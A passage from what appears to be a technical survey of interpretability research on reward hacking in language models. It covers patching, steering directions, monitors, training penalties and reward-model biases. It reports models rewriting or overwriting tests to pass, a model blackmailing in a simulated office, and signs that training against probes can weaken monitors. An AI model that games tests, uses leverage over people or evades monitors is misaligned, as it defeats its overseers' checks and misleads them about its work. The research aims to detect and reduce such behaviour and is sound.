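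| AIME-2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH (easy) | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

On MATH-500, 79 questions opened the gate, and the answers to 19 of them became wrong. The other 60 answers stayed right, so by this test most of the suspected cases either didn't depend on the shortcut or depended on it in ways the intervention didn't reach. Yan and colleagues had selected questions that the trained model got right, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Rerunning the questions without intervening, and again with 50 other neurons suppressed, would show how many of the 19 errors came from suppressing the original neurons in particular.

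Scores on AIME-2025 and LiveMathBench did not change because the gate never opened, so the intervention was never applied. These results show that the probe gives few false alarms on those benchmarks, but not whether the intervention harms reasoning. A probe that recognised the style of MATH-500 questions could also give few false alarms there. Testing the probe on MATH-500 questions that the model had always solved, and on new questions in the same style, would help show whether it is responding to style.

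Evidence independent of the circuit supports memorisation. Mingqi Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards didn't. This suggests that the spurious gains depend on familiar questions. Yan and colleagues add good evidence that some of the responsible weight changes are in layers 18 to 20, but they haven't found a sufficient circuit or shown that retrieval begins in those layers.

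Changing the numbers in MATH-500 questions would give a sharper test. If layers 18 to 20 trigger a memorised answer, patching their activations from the original question into the altered one should often make the model give the original answer, which is now wrong. If the layers help with calculation, the patch should not favour that answer over other wrong answers. This test would not require sorting questions by whether training had fixed them.

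### Is recalling an answer reward hacking?

A model that recites a benchmark answer games the benchmark, in the sense that it scores well without doing the task the test was meant to measure. In Yan and colleagues' model, though, recall seems to have been a side effect of the training rather than an exploit of the training reward. A random reward doesn't favour recalled answers, and a reward for incorrect answers penalises recalling the right one, so higher reward can't be why the model learned to recall answers.

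It is better to call this a shortcut that training happened to favour. The distinction affects what a developer should do. Fixing the loophole in a reward should stop a model from learning to exploit it, but a better reward may not stop a model from recalling memorised answers, since those answers are correct and will earn the reward, so the developer needs new test questions. The distinction also limits how far the results carry over, because a mechanism that retrieves "4" may have nothing in common with one that detects an editable test file.

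### Models whose internals are closed

Patching requires access to activations, which companies don't provide for their most capable models. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much researchers can learn without that access. They studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in chess and 6 × 6 tic-tac-toe. The models could run commands, which let them cheat by tampering with the game. The work took two weeks and cost about $3,000.

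In tic-tac-toe, a win earned 10 points, and a draw or a loss cost 1. The model could also buy a hint that gave it the best move, at a price the experimenters varied. This gave it a legitimate way to win against an opponent that it would otherwise lose to. They measured

hint-hack ratio = runs with a hint / (runs with a hint + runs with a hack)

All three models used fewer hints and cheated more as the point penalty for a hint rose. At a penalty of 11 points, winning with one hint is no better than losing, and the models almost never used one. In tic-tac-toe, Gemini 3 Pro cheated the most and GPT-5 the least at every penalty. Without the option of a hint, hack rates were close to either 0 or 100%, so leaving hints out would have hidden most of this variation. As in the patching design, the experiment changes one thing and compares rates over repeated runs, but it changes the scoring in the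 prompt instead of an activation.

Kroiz and colleagues also used the model's own actions as mediators. An action is one command and its result, along with the reasoning before it. They kept a transcript up to a given action and sampled 20 continuations, then did the same from just before the action:

importance of an action = average outcome with the action kept − average outcome when the model chooses again

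For o3, the important action was trying to read the opponent's source code. The attempt always failed and gave o3 no useful information, because the experimenters had compiled the code. Keeping the attempt in the transcript still made hacking more likely. In runs where o3 went straight to its practice game, the hint-hack ratio rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 over the next few actions. These results come from four transcripts. With 20 samples, a ratio near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.11, so the pattern across transcripts is stronger evidence than any single difference.

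The measure can also miss an important action that the model nearly always takes. Suppose a model hacks 60% of the time after reading a file and 10% of the time otherwise, and it reads the file in 90% of runs. Sampling from before the action gives a hack rate of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. The measured importance is only 60 − 55 = 5 points, although reading the file raises the hack rate by 50 points.

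Resampling can replace patching for finding which visible step leads to a hack. It can't show which part of the network is responsible, or whether the hack was caused by the command itself or the hidden reasoning that came with it. For GPT-5, Kroiz and colleagues found no clear pattern among the actions. They think a sentence-by-sentence analysis might have found one, but the companies release only summaries of the reasoning, and researchers can't resample from those.

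They also varied how hard the game seemed by letting the model win or lose a practice game first. o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after a loss. When the prompt merely stated the result, the effect mostly disappeared for o3 and was weaker for GPT-5. Similarly, a prompt that describes a test file as protected may not put a model into the same state as trying to edit the file and failing, so patching between two such descriptions could miss a mechanism that responds to experience.

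## Internal directions that raise or lower reward hacking

Patching takes its replacement values from a second run, which is hard to arrange for a long coding session. Steering needs no second run. The researcher chooses a direction in the activations, such as one that seems to track cheating, adds a multiple of it while the model works, and counts how often the model cheats. This is simple enough to do on whole programming tasks, and much of the recent causal evidence about reward hacking comes from steering.

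### Finding a direction and moving along it

The most common way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. The researcher collects activations from examples with some property (h⁺) and examples without it (h⁻), at the same layer, and subtracts the averages:

d = average of h⁺ − average of h⁻

A linear probe also gives a direction. It scores an activation h as w · h + b, and the score rises fastest along w. An SAE gives thousands of directions, one for each feature, and the researcher picks those whose labels or effects seem relevant.

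These methods can give different directions. A difference of means includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, so if the hacking examples are longer, the direction will partly track length. A probe only has to separate the examples, so it may rely on a small difference that later layers don't use. An SAE learns its features without labels, so it may not have one for hacking.

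Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector v. The dot product v · h measures how far an activation h extends along v, and researchers change that component in three main ways.

| Intervention | New activation | Effect on the component along v |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αv | Shifts it by α (a negative α subtracts) |
| Projecting out | h − (v · h)v | Sets it to 0 |
| Capping | h − max(0, v · h − τ)v | Lowers it to τ if it is higher, and otherwise leaves it alone |

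Suppose activations average (4, 2) on hacking examples and (1, −2) on honest ones. The difference is d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The component along v averages 4 for hacking examples and −1 for honest ones. An activation of (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 5v, the full difference between the averages, lowers this component to −3, which is below the honest average. Projecting out v sets it to 0, which is above the honest average.

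*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) compares capping with addition. The argument for capping is that it acts only when the component is already unusually high, so the total change is smaller and less likely to push the model into states it would never otherwise reach.

### Steering is not mediation

A successful steering experiment shows that moving activations along a direction can change how often a model hacks. Mediation is the stronger claim that, without any intervention, hacking depends on how the activations' component along that direction varies.

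Suppose a model hacks in 40% of runs when the test file is editable and 10% when it is read-only. The component along some direction averages 2.2 in the editable runs and 2.0 in the read-only ones, and each extra unit raises the hack rate by 5 percentage points. Adding 6 units would raise the rate by 30 points, as much as making the file editable does. But making the file editable raises the component by only 0.2, which accounts for 1 of those 30 points, so almost all of its effect on hacking comes through something other than this component.

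To test mediation, the researcher can replace the component with its value from a matched run:

patched activation = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

This is the one-dimensional case of the swap used in distributed alignment search. Projecting out a direction is closer to this swap than adding it is, because projection tests whether the model still hacks without the direction. However, like zero ablation, it also removes the part of the component that is the same in every run.

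Swapping the component between prompts can also miss a real effect. If a model trained to hack has a high component on every prompt, the swap changes nothing even if the hacking depends on that component. Swapping it between checkpoints from before and after the training would be a better test.

### Controls

Cheating on a programming task takes several correct steps, so almost any large disturbance to the model's activations will reduce it. A basic control is to steer along random directions by the same distance as along the direction being tested. This distance is usually expressed as a fraction of the residual stream's typical size.

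Random directions are a weak control for projecting out a direction. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/√5000, or 1.4%, of the activation's length, so removing it has almost no effect. A difference of means computed from shuffled labels is a stricter control, because it tends to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. A direction for another real concept is stricter still.

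The researcher also needs to measure how often the model solves tasks honestly. If steering halves both the cheating and the honest solutions, it may simply have made the model worse at programming. Testing in new environments, with loopholes that weren't used to find the direction, helps rule out a direction that tracks a detail of the original environments, such as the name of a test function.

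Finally, the outcome measured has to be behaviour. *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous submission, describes training Qwen-3 models to be flattering or long-winded and then steering along a "sycophancy" direction, but it measured success by whether a probe classed the steered activations as sycophantic. Pushing activations far enough across the probe's boundary will always change how it classes them, so this shows nothing about what the model would write. The models' measured sycophancy was also practically identical (0.408 for the ordinary model, 0.407 for the one trained to flatter). The paper takes this as evidence of a hidden disposition, but the training may not have worked.

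### Recognising a loophole

Beigi, Jin and Huang used most of these controls in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, along with Llama and OLMo models, on competition programming problems with flawed tests. A model could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting the program early, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. An attempt counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones. By the end of training, the 14-billion-parameter model hacked about 65% of the time.

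They hypothesize that training on flawed tests first teaches a model three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and identifying the loophole that explains any mismatch. To measure these abilities, they showed each checkpoint the same finished solutions and asked it about them directly. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. For each ability, the direction was the average activation before answers that scored 4 or 5, minus the average before answers that scored 0 or 1.

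The directions were good predictors, scoring 0.85 to 0.90 on held-out examples and 0.81 to 0.86 on kinds of exploit that were not used to build them. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The three signals appeared at around steps 22, 43 and 96 of training, and sustained hacking began at around step 164. This order is consistent with the abilities leading to the hacking, but some of the many changes during training will precede hacking without causing it.

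The intervention is better evidence. Removing all three directions from the 14-billion-parameter model lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions, shuffled-label directions or a direction for coding success. Adding them raised it. Accuracy on coding problems with no evaluator to exploit barely moved, from 61% to 59%, whereas removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 44%. General damage to the model's programming therefore can't explain the result. (The paper describes projecting the directions out, but its printed formula omits the dot product v · h and, taken literally, would subtract a fixed amount.)

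It is less clear what the directions do. Removing them also led to fewer honest but incomplete solutions that pass the flawed tests, and to more outright failures. The directions seem to help the model pass weak tests by any means, including cheating. Beigi and colleagues therefore describe the result as evidence of causal involvement, not as a clean remedy.

Their other experiments suggest that a model can recognise a loophole without exploiting it. When they switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. It could still answer all three questions well for about 73% of a fixed set of hacks, almost the same share as before. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking resumed in 22 steps.

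| Model | Hacks on which it answered all three questions well | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 10% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 62% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 78% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 82% | 48% |

The smallest model neither recognised the loopholes nor used them much, while Llama recognised them best but hacked less than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. This suggests that recognising a loophole is something like a prerequisite for using it. Removing a prerequisite reduces hacking, but doesn't show why a model that knows about a loophole uses it. Beigi and colleagues could test whether the three components carry only the ability to recognise loopholes by swapping them between the hacking checkpoint and the one retrained on complete tests. Both checkpoints have that ability, so if the components carry nothing else, the swap should hardly change the hack rate.

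### A cheating direction spread over many layers

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from UC San Diego, looked for a direction for cheating itself. It used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description, so any passing solution must violate the description. The thesis computed the direction as a difference of means between contrasting examples and subtracted it from the residual stream of a coding model, either only while the model processed the prompt or throughout the run.

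| Steering | Cheating, 103 tasks | Legitimate solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| While processing the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering during the prompt cut cheating by 51% and legitimate solutions by 46%. A model that had become worse at programming would show much the same pattern. Steering throughout looks more selective, since it cut cheating by 87% and legitimate solutions by 42%, but the 87% drop is a fall from about eight tasks to one.

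On the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat, the order reversed. With steering during the prompt, the model never cheated and solved 31.3% of tasks legitimately, while with steering throughout, it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50% legitimately. These percentages would fit a set of 16 tasks, so the difference in cheating would be one task.

The thesis found that it had to change many layers at once to suppress cheating, and concluded that the direction is distributed across layers. Later layers may restore the signal when only one layer changes, as in self-repair. Alternatively, changing many layers may work because the total change is larger. The residual stream is a running sum, so subtracting the same vector at 20 layers can remove up to 20 times as much by the end. Steering one layer with the same total strength would help distinguish these explanations. Beigi and colleagues got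 their effect by changing one layer for each of their three directions, so changing reward hacking doesn't always require intervening on many layers.

The thesis also suggests that the model commits to cheating mainly while it processes the prompt, since steering at that stage was enough. But later tokens can attend to the altered prompt activations, so steering could also affect a much later decision.

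### Desperation, calm and tasks that go badly

Some of the directions that change reward hacking are not obviously related to tests or loopholes. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, ran the stories back through it, and recorded the activations characteristic of each emotion. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

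They then gave the model coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After a correct solution was too slow, the model found that all the test inputs shared a mathematical property, and wrote a fast shortcut that works only for lists with that property. The component along the "desperate" direction was low on the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model began to reason about cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

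Steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking across a set of similar tasks, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. In those cases, the tone would not have warned someone monitoring only the text. Concluding that the model was hiding anything would require evidence about features for concealment.

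The "desperate" component may well explain why the model cheats on one attempt and not on another, but whether that makes it the mechanism of the cheating depends on what needs explaining. Failures raise the component, and raising the component increases cheating, so it plausibly mediates the effect of failure on cheating. Anthropic's steering experiments don't measure how much of that effect it mediates. To measure this, researchers could leave the failures in the transcript, hold the component at its value from before the first failure, and see how much of the extra cheating disappears.

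The "desperate" direction doesn't explain how the model cheats, because other parts of the network have to find the property that the test inputs share and write code that uses it. The direction also isn't specific to tests. An earlier snapshot of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs of a simulated office scenario, and steering towards "desperate" raised that rate too, while steering towards "calm" lowered it. A general state like this is better described as a modulator, a real cause of cheating that acts on a mechanism elsewhere in the network. Suppressing it might reduce cheating without making the model less able to cheat, and would also change a good deal of unrelated behaviour.

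The effects of such states can also change with the strength of steering, which an experiment at a single strength would miss. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the compromising secret to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) reports large effects from a related direction, "task badness", which tracks whether a task is going badly. On one impossible task, the unsteered model cheated 97% of the time, and subtracting the direction steadily reduced this to zero. On another, adding the direction at 12.5% of the residual stream's size raised cheating from 41% to 75%, and adding it at 25% raised cheating to 87%. The direction reduced cheating more than any other independently constructed direction in the comparison.

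*Breaking Bad* also checked whether the model recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. It always did, over a range of steering in which cheating went from 39% to 97%, so the steering didn't work by making the model overlook the contradiction. The paper attributes the effect to persistence, which it distinguishes from desperation.

If that is right, the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On an impossible task, a persistent model can pass the tests only by cheating, while a model that gives up early looks honest. On a hard but solvable task, the same persistence might produce more honest solutions. The experiments with "desperate" and "calm" also used impossible tasks, so persistence might explain some of their effect too. Repeating both studies on solvable tasks with a loophole would distinguish a tendency to cheat from a reluctance to stop.

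Steering a model towards a particular task context can have similarly broad effects. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a direction in Qwen3.6-27B from pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair stating that answers would be graded automatically. Steering along this direction at a single layer changed the model's reward hacking, violent actions, falsehoods and Machiavellian traits.

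### Detecting hacks without intervening

A direction or classifier can help monitor reward hacking without helping to cause it. School of Reward Hacks, a dataset by Taylor and colleagues (2025), contains answers that game the scoring of otherwise harmless tasks. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* used it to train adapters, small sets of additional weights, for versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It trained control adapters on ordinary instructions and the others on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples.

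The researchers trained SAEs on activations from the last four layers, then trained linear classifiers to tell the hacking adapter from the control adapter. The monitor averages the classifiers' scores over the whole answer or chain of thought and flags the text if the average reaches 0.5. They compared its flags with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers using the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed hacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match. For the adapters trained on some hacking data, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

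The classifiers learned to separate two adapters, so they may detect the effects of training more than the hacking itself. Narrow training can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text, and if an adapter hacks on most prompts, a classifier can predict most of its hacks just by identifying the adapter. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking data, which fits either explanation. Comparing hacks with honest answers from the same adapter would be more informative.

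*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) tested adapters trained on the same dataset in agents, which are models that act over many steps, in a simulated household and a simulated web shop. The tendency to hack carried over into the agents' actions, especially where the environment offered a proxy reward to exploit. The researchers also subtracted a reward-hack direction, either at every step or only when a monitoring score passed a threshold. They treat this as a way to probe causes rather than a complete mitigation, and conclude that activation signals need to be combined with information about the agent's situation.

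### Internal scores as a training signal

Developers can also use an internal score during training, by lowering the reward for attempts that score high. *From Rebound to Remedy* compared this with directly suppressing the direction used to compute the score, in models that could rewrite the tests that graded them.

The direction came from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to code. In one pair, the first sentence suggests closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric rewards closures, and the second suggests fixing the problem. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two kinds of sentence. It separated hacking attempts from the rest with a score of 97, where guessing scores 50. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 51 to 57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely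 than this direction did.

During training, the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the algorithm reinforced those with above-average rewards. The more successful version of the penalty adjusts an attempt's reward when its shortcut score is above the group's average:

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is how many standard deviations the score is above the average, and σ is a function that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. The score is presumably read at the end of each attempt. The paper describes reading it at the last token of the prompt, but all 16 attempts share the same prompt and would get the same score.

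The choice of α matters a lot. A successful hack receives a reward of 3.5, while code that compiles but fails the tests receives 0.5. For a hack with z = 1, σ is about 0.73. With α = 1, the hack's adjusted reward is 3.5 × 0.27 ≈ 0.9, which is still more than an honest failure receives. With α = 2, it is 3.5 × (−0.46) ≈ −1.6, which is less. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, had a hack rate of 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

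| Method used in training | Phi-4-mini: hack rate | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Projecting out the direction | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the internal score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

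The solve rates come from tests that the models could not rewrite. Models trained without access to the tests had solve rates of 15.2% and 6.8%, so the internal penalty recovered most of the lost ability. The penalty also lowered Qwen3-8B's hack rate from 75.2% to 16.0%.

The success of the penalty is not evidence that the shortcut direction causes hacking. The penalty changes which attempts training reinforces, and any accurate detector could do that. The judge, for example, did nearly as well without access to the activations. Projecting out the direction does test whether it causes hacking, and this had a smaller effect. The paper suggests that the model's weights adapted to bypass the blocked direction, but no experiment checked this.

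The penalty compares attempts at the same problem, so if all 16 are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. This may explain some of the hacking that remained.

*Steering RL Training* (2025) used a probe in a similar way on Qwen3-4B, which could overwrite the function that checked its code. Without intervention, the trained model hacked 79% of the time. With a penalty whenever the probe flagged an attempt, none of the three training runs ended in hacking, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. When the penalty was based instead on correct labels with 10% deliberately flipped, one of three runs learned to hack. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe might detect precursors of hacking as well as the hacks themselves. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them was less reliable, and one of three runs with the probe learned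 to hack.

Training against an internal detector can weaken it, because training reinforces anything that lowers the detector's score, including changes that hide the signal but leave the hacking intact. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* raises the same concern. In the *Steering RL Training* runs that ended in hacking, the accuracy of the monitors (probes and language model judges) fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In a run that hacked despite a probe, later attempts contained more superfluous comments and misleading explanations of the code. There were too few such runs to establish that the models had learned to evade the monitors.

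## Causal tests on reward models

Steering and patching can also be applied to the source of the reward. Qualities such as helpfulness have no automatic check, so developers collect pairs of answers, record which one people prefer, and train a reward model to predict these preferences. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes the usual design, a language model whose output layer produces a single score instead of a logit for every token. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

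probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability is about 88%.

Developers then train another model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. If the reward model favors longer answers, the policy can raise its score by padding. Before training any policy, researchers can find this flaw by comparing the reward model's scores for a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Testing the reward model also avoids the sampling problem that makes cheating hard to study with activation patching, because the reward model takes a finished answer as input and produces one number.

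### Patching a single score

The score is a simple function of the residual stream at the last token:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the final residual stream (after LayerNorm), and w and b are fixed after training. To patch a reward model, a researcher runs it on a good and a bad answer to the same question and measures how each patch changes the gap between their scores.

Suppose two attention heads determine the score. Head L adds 3 if the answer is long, and head C adds 2 if it is correct.

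| Answer | L adds | C adds | Score | Gap (good − bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: short and correct | 0 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Bad: long and wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Bad, with L patched from good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bad, with C patched from good | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The reward model prefers the wrong answer by 1 point. Patching L reverses this preference, while patching C makes it stronger, so the error comes from L. But the two answers differ in both length and correctness, so this pair can't show that L responds to length. We could test that with a second pair, in which one answer is long, the other is short, and both are wrong. Patching L should then change the score by 3, and patching C should change nothing.

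Length is a hard cue to patch because a long and a short answer can't have the same number of tokens. One solution is to patch only the activations at the last token of each answer, from which the model computes the score.

### When attribution and patching disagree

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) released a software library for such experiments and tried it on two 32-layer reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B produces one score, while ArmoRM-Llama3-8B combines scores for 19 objectives, with weights that depend on the prompt. The experiments used about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

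The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the score splits into one contribution per component, equal to w · (the component's output at the last token). Nadaf calls this linear attribution. Unlike attribution patching, it uses no gradients and does not estimate the effect of a patch. By this measure, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category reported, in both models.

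Nadaf then noised each of the 64 attention and MLP layers by replacing its activations on the preferred answer with those from the rejected one. If attribution were a good guide to causal importance, the components with the largest contributions would also have the largest patching effects. The table gives the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
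|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution did not predict the patching effects. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions but almost no patching effect, while the first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31 points.

Of the 695 pairs, Nadaf patched only the first in each of three categories, so each correlation comes from one pair of answers. Nadaf acknowledges this but considers the overall conclusion robust because it held in all six cases.

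The proposed explanation is that other pathways compensate when a late MLP is patched, but nothing can replace the early layers. That could be true of many components, but it can't easily explain the result for the last MLP, because no later layer can compensate for it. Only the final LayerNorm comes between its output and the score, so patching it at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers.

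A simpler explanation is the way the library patches activations. Attribution uses only the last token, but the library patches every position up to the length of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token is never patched, so patching the last MLP has exactly zero effect. If it is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the other answer. Patching an early MLP replaces its activations across most of the answer with activations from unrelated words. The 30-point effect is nearly five times the average gap within helpfulness pairs (6.4 points), which suggests that the patch disrupted the model as well as transferring the difference in quality.

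Repeating the experiment at the last token of each answer would remove this mismatch. To test for redundancy, Nadaf could patch the last three MLPs together and check whether the joint effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Both tests need many more pairs. At about 30 minutes per pair, patching all 695 would take nearly 350 hours per model, but a random sample of 50 would be a large improvement.

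Nadaf also steered Skywork along directions for six concepts. All six raised the score, including confidence and hedging, which are near opposites. For every concept, the score rose by about 2.9 times the cosine similarity between its direction and w. The formula for the score predicts this if the added vector reaches the end of the network almost unchanged. The steering results therefore add little information beyond the similarities, and they don't show that Skywork relies on these concepts when it scores ordinary answers.

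### Adjusting for suspicious features

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. Developers use them to guide a search, in which a policy proposes several next steps and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, give an example in which one step requires 5 ≤ *x* ≤ −5. The step scored 0.973 even though no number satisfies this condition, and it led to a wrong final answer.

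They attribute such errors to confounding. A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If doctors mostly give a drug to young patients, who tend to recover anyway, age makes the drug look better than it is. Backdoor adjustment corrects for this by estimating the outcome separately at each age and averaging the results according to how common each age is in the whole population:

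average outcome if everyone had X = sum over z of (average outcome given X and Z = z) × P(Z = z)

In this account, X is the reasoning, the outcome is its score, and Z is a feature unrelated to correctness, such as a stock phrase. Writers use the phrase in some kinds of reasoning, and annotators reward the phrase whether or not the reasoning is sound.

The method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on each layer of the reward model.
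2. Label the steps that are wrong but score highly as hacked, and all others as normal. Select the SAE features whose average activity differs clearly between the two groups (a t-statistic above 4 or below −4).
3. For each new step, set the selected features to a range of typical values, compute the score for each, and average the scores according to how common each value is.

Suppose a step would score 0.9 with a feature active and 0.4 with it inactive, and the feature is active in 20% of all steps. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, whether or not the feature was active in this step.

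Song and colleagues tested two reward models with three policies on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations, by 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Intervening on the selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed the scores of normal steps. Intervening on random features had almost no effect on either. This is good evidence that the selected features influence the score.

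A t-test can select features whose activation differs between hacked and other steps, but it doesn't show that they are confounders. A feature might be more active on hacked steps because those steps are about inequalities or come from harder problems. With enough data, even a trivial difference passes the test. If each group had 10,000 steps, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would give a t-statistic of about 4.2. The test also selects features that are less active on hacked steps, and one of these might be a sign of correct reasoning. Averaging over its values would discard information that the reward model should use.

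Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how this kind of feature selection can go wrong. They trained an SAE on a language model's activations from 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, and a subset of its features separated the two groups cleanly. They conclude that these features mostly track whether a solution is complete, not whether its reasoning is good. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and a classifier that saw only the text also separated the groups fairly well (0.75 on held-out examples, where guessing scores 0.5). They did not test the features by intervening on them.

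Song and colleagues' causal diagram also has a problem. A reward model computes features from the text and a score from those features, so inside the network the features are mediators, like the aspirin in Pearl's example. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws the diagram this way, with both useful and spurious factors coming after the prompt and response. Song and colleagues' diagram may correctly describe how annotators' habits got into the training data, but their method edits the trained network, where the features are mediators.

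Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it. This is desirable if the feature detects a stock phrase but harmful if it detects a valid argument, and the t-test can't distinguish the two cases. A better test would be to rewrite a correct step and a wrong one, each with and without the suspected phrase, and check whether the feature responds to the phrase, the correctness or both.

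### Biases that one direction can remove

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, started with named biases and constructed examples to test each one. They studied four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each bias, they computed the difference between the mean final-layer activations for two sets of answers, such as verbose and concise ones, and projected this direction out. Where the score is linear in these activations, the projection is equivalent to changing the weight vector w to ignore the direction. This method can correct the score but can't identify where in the network the bias begins.

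The length test used GSM8K problems, each paired with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one, before and after the length direction was removed.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
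| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa seemed to do well on verbose answers only because it favoured length. With the length direction removed, it did no better than guessing. The recent models had the opposite bias and often rejected correct answers for being long, perhaps because their developers had tried to train out a preference for length. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of them and barely changed accuracy on concise answers, so the improvement isn't a side effect of general damage.

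The reward models were also biased towards confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and removing the corresponding direction almost eliminated this penalty. But on multiple-choice GSM8K questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, the removal also reduced how often it preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one, from 100% to 60%. This is a drawback, since Fein and colleagues themselves say that a capable reward model should prefer the direct answer.

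Sycophancy was harder to remove. When users suggested wrong answers to questions that the reward models could otherwise get right, the models favoured those answers 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced agreement with correct suggestions too. On one benchmark, it lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 55.4% to 52.4%, and with correct ones from 78.0% to 19.6%. Nadaf had reported that an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM strongly penalised sycophancy, but that result came from two pairs of answers.

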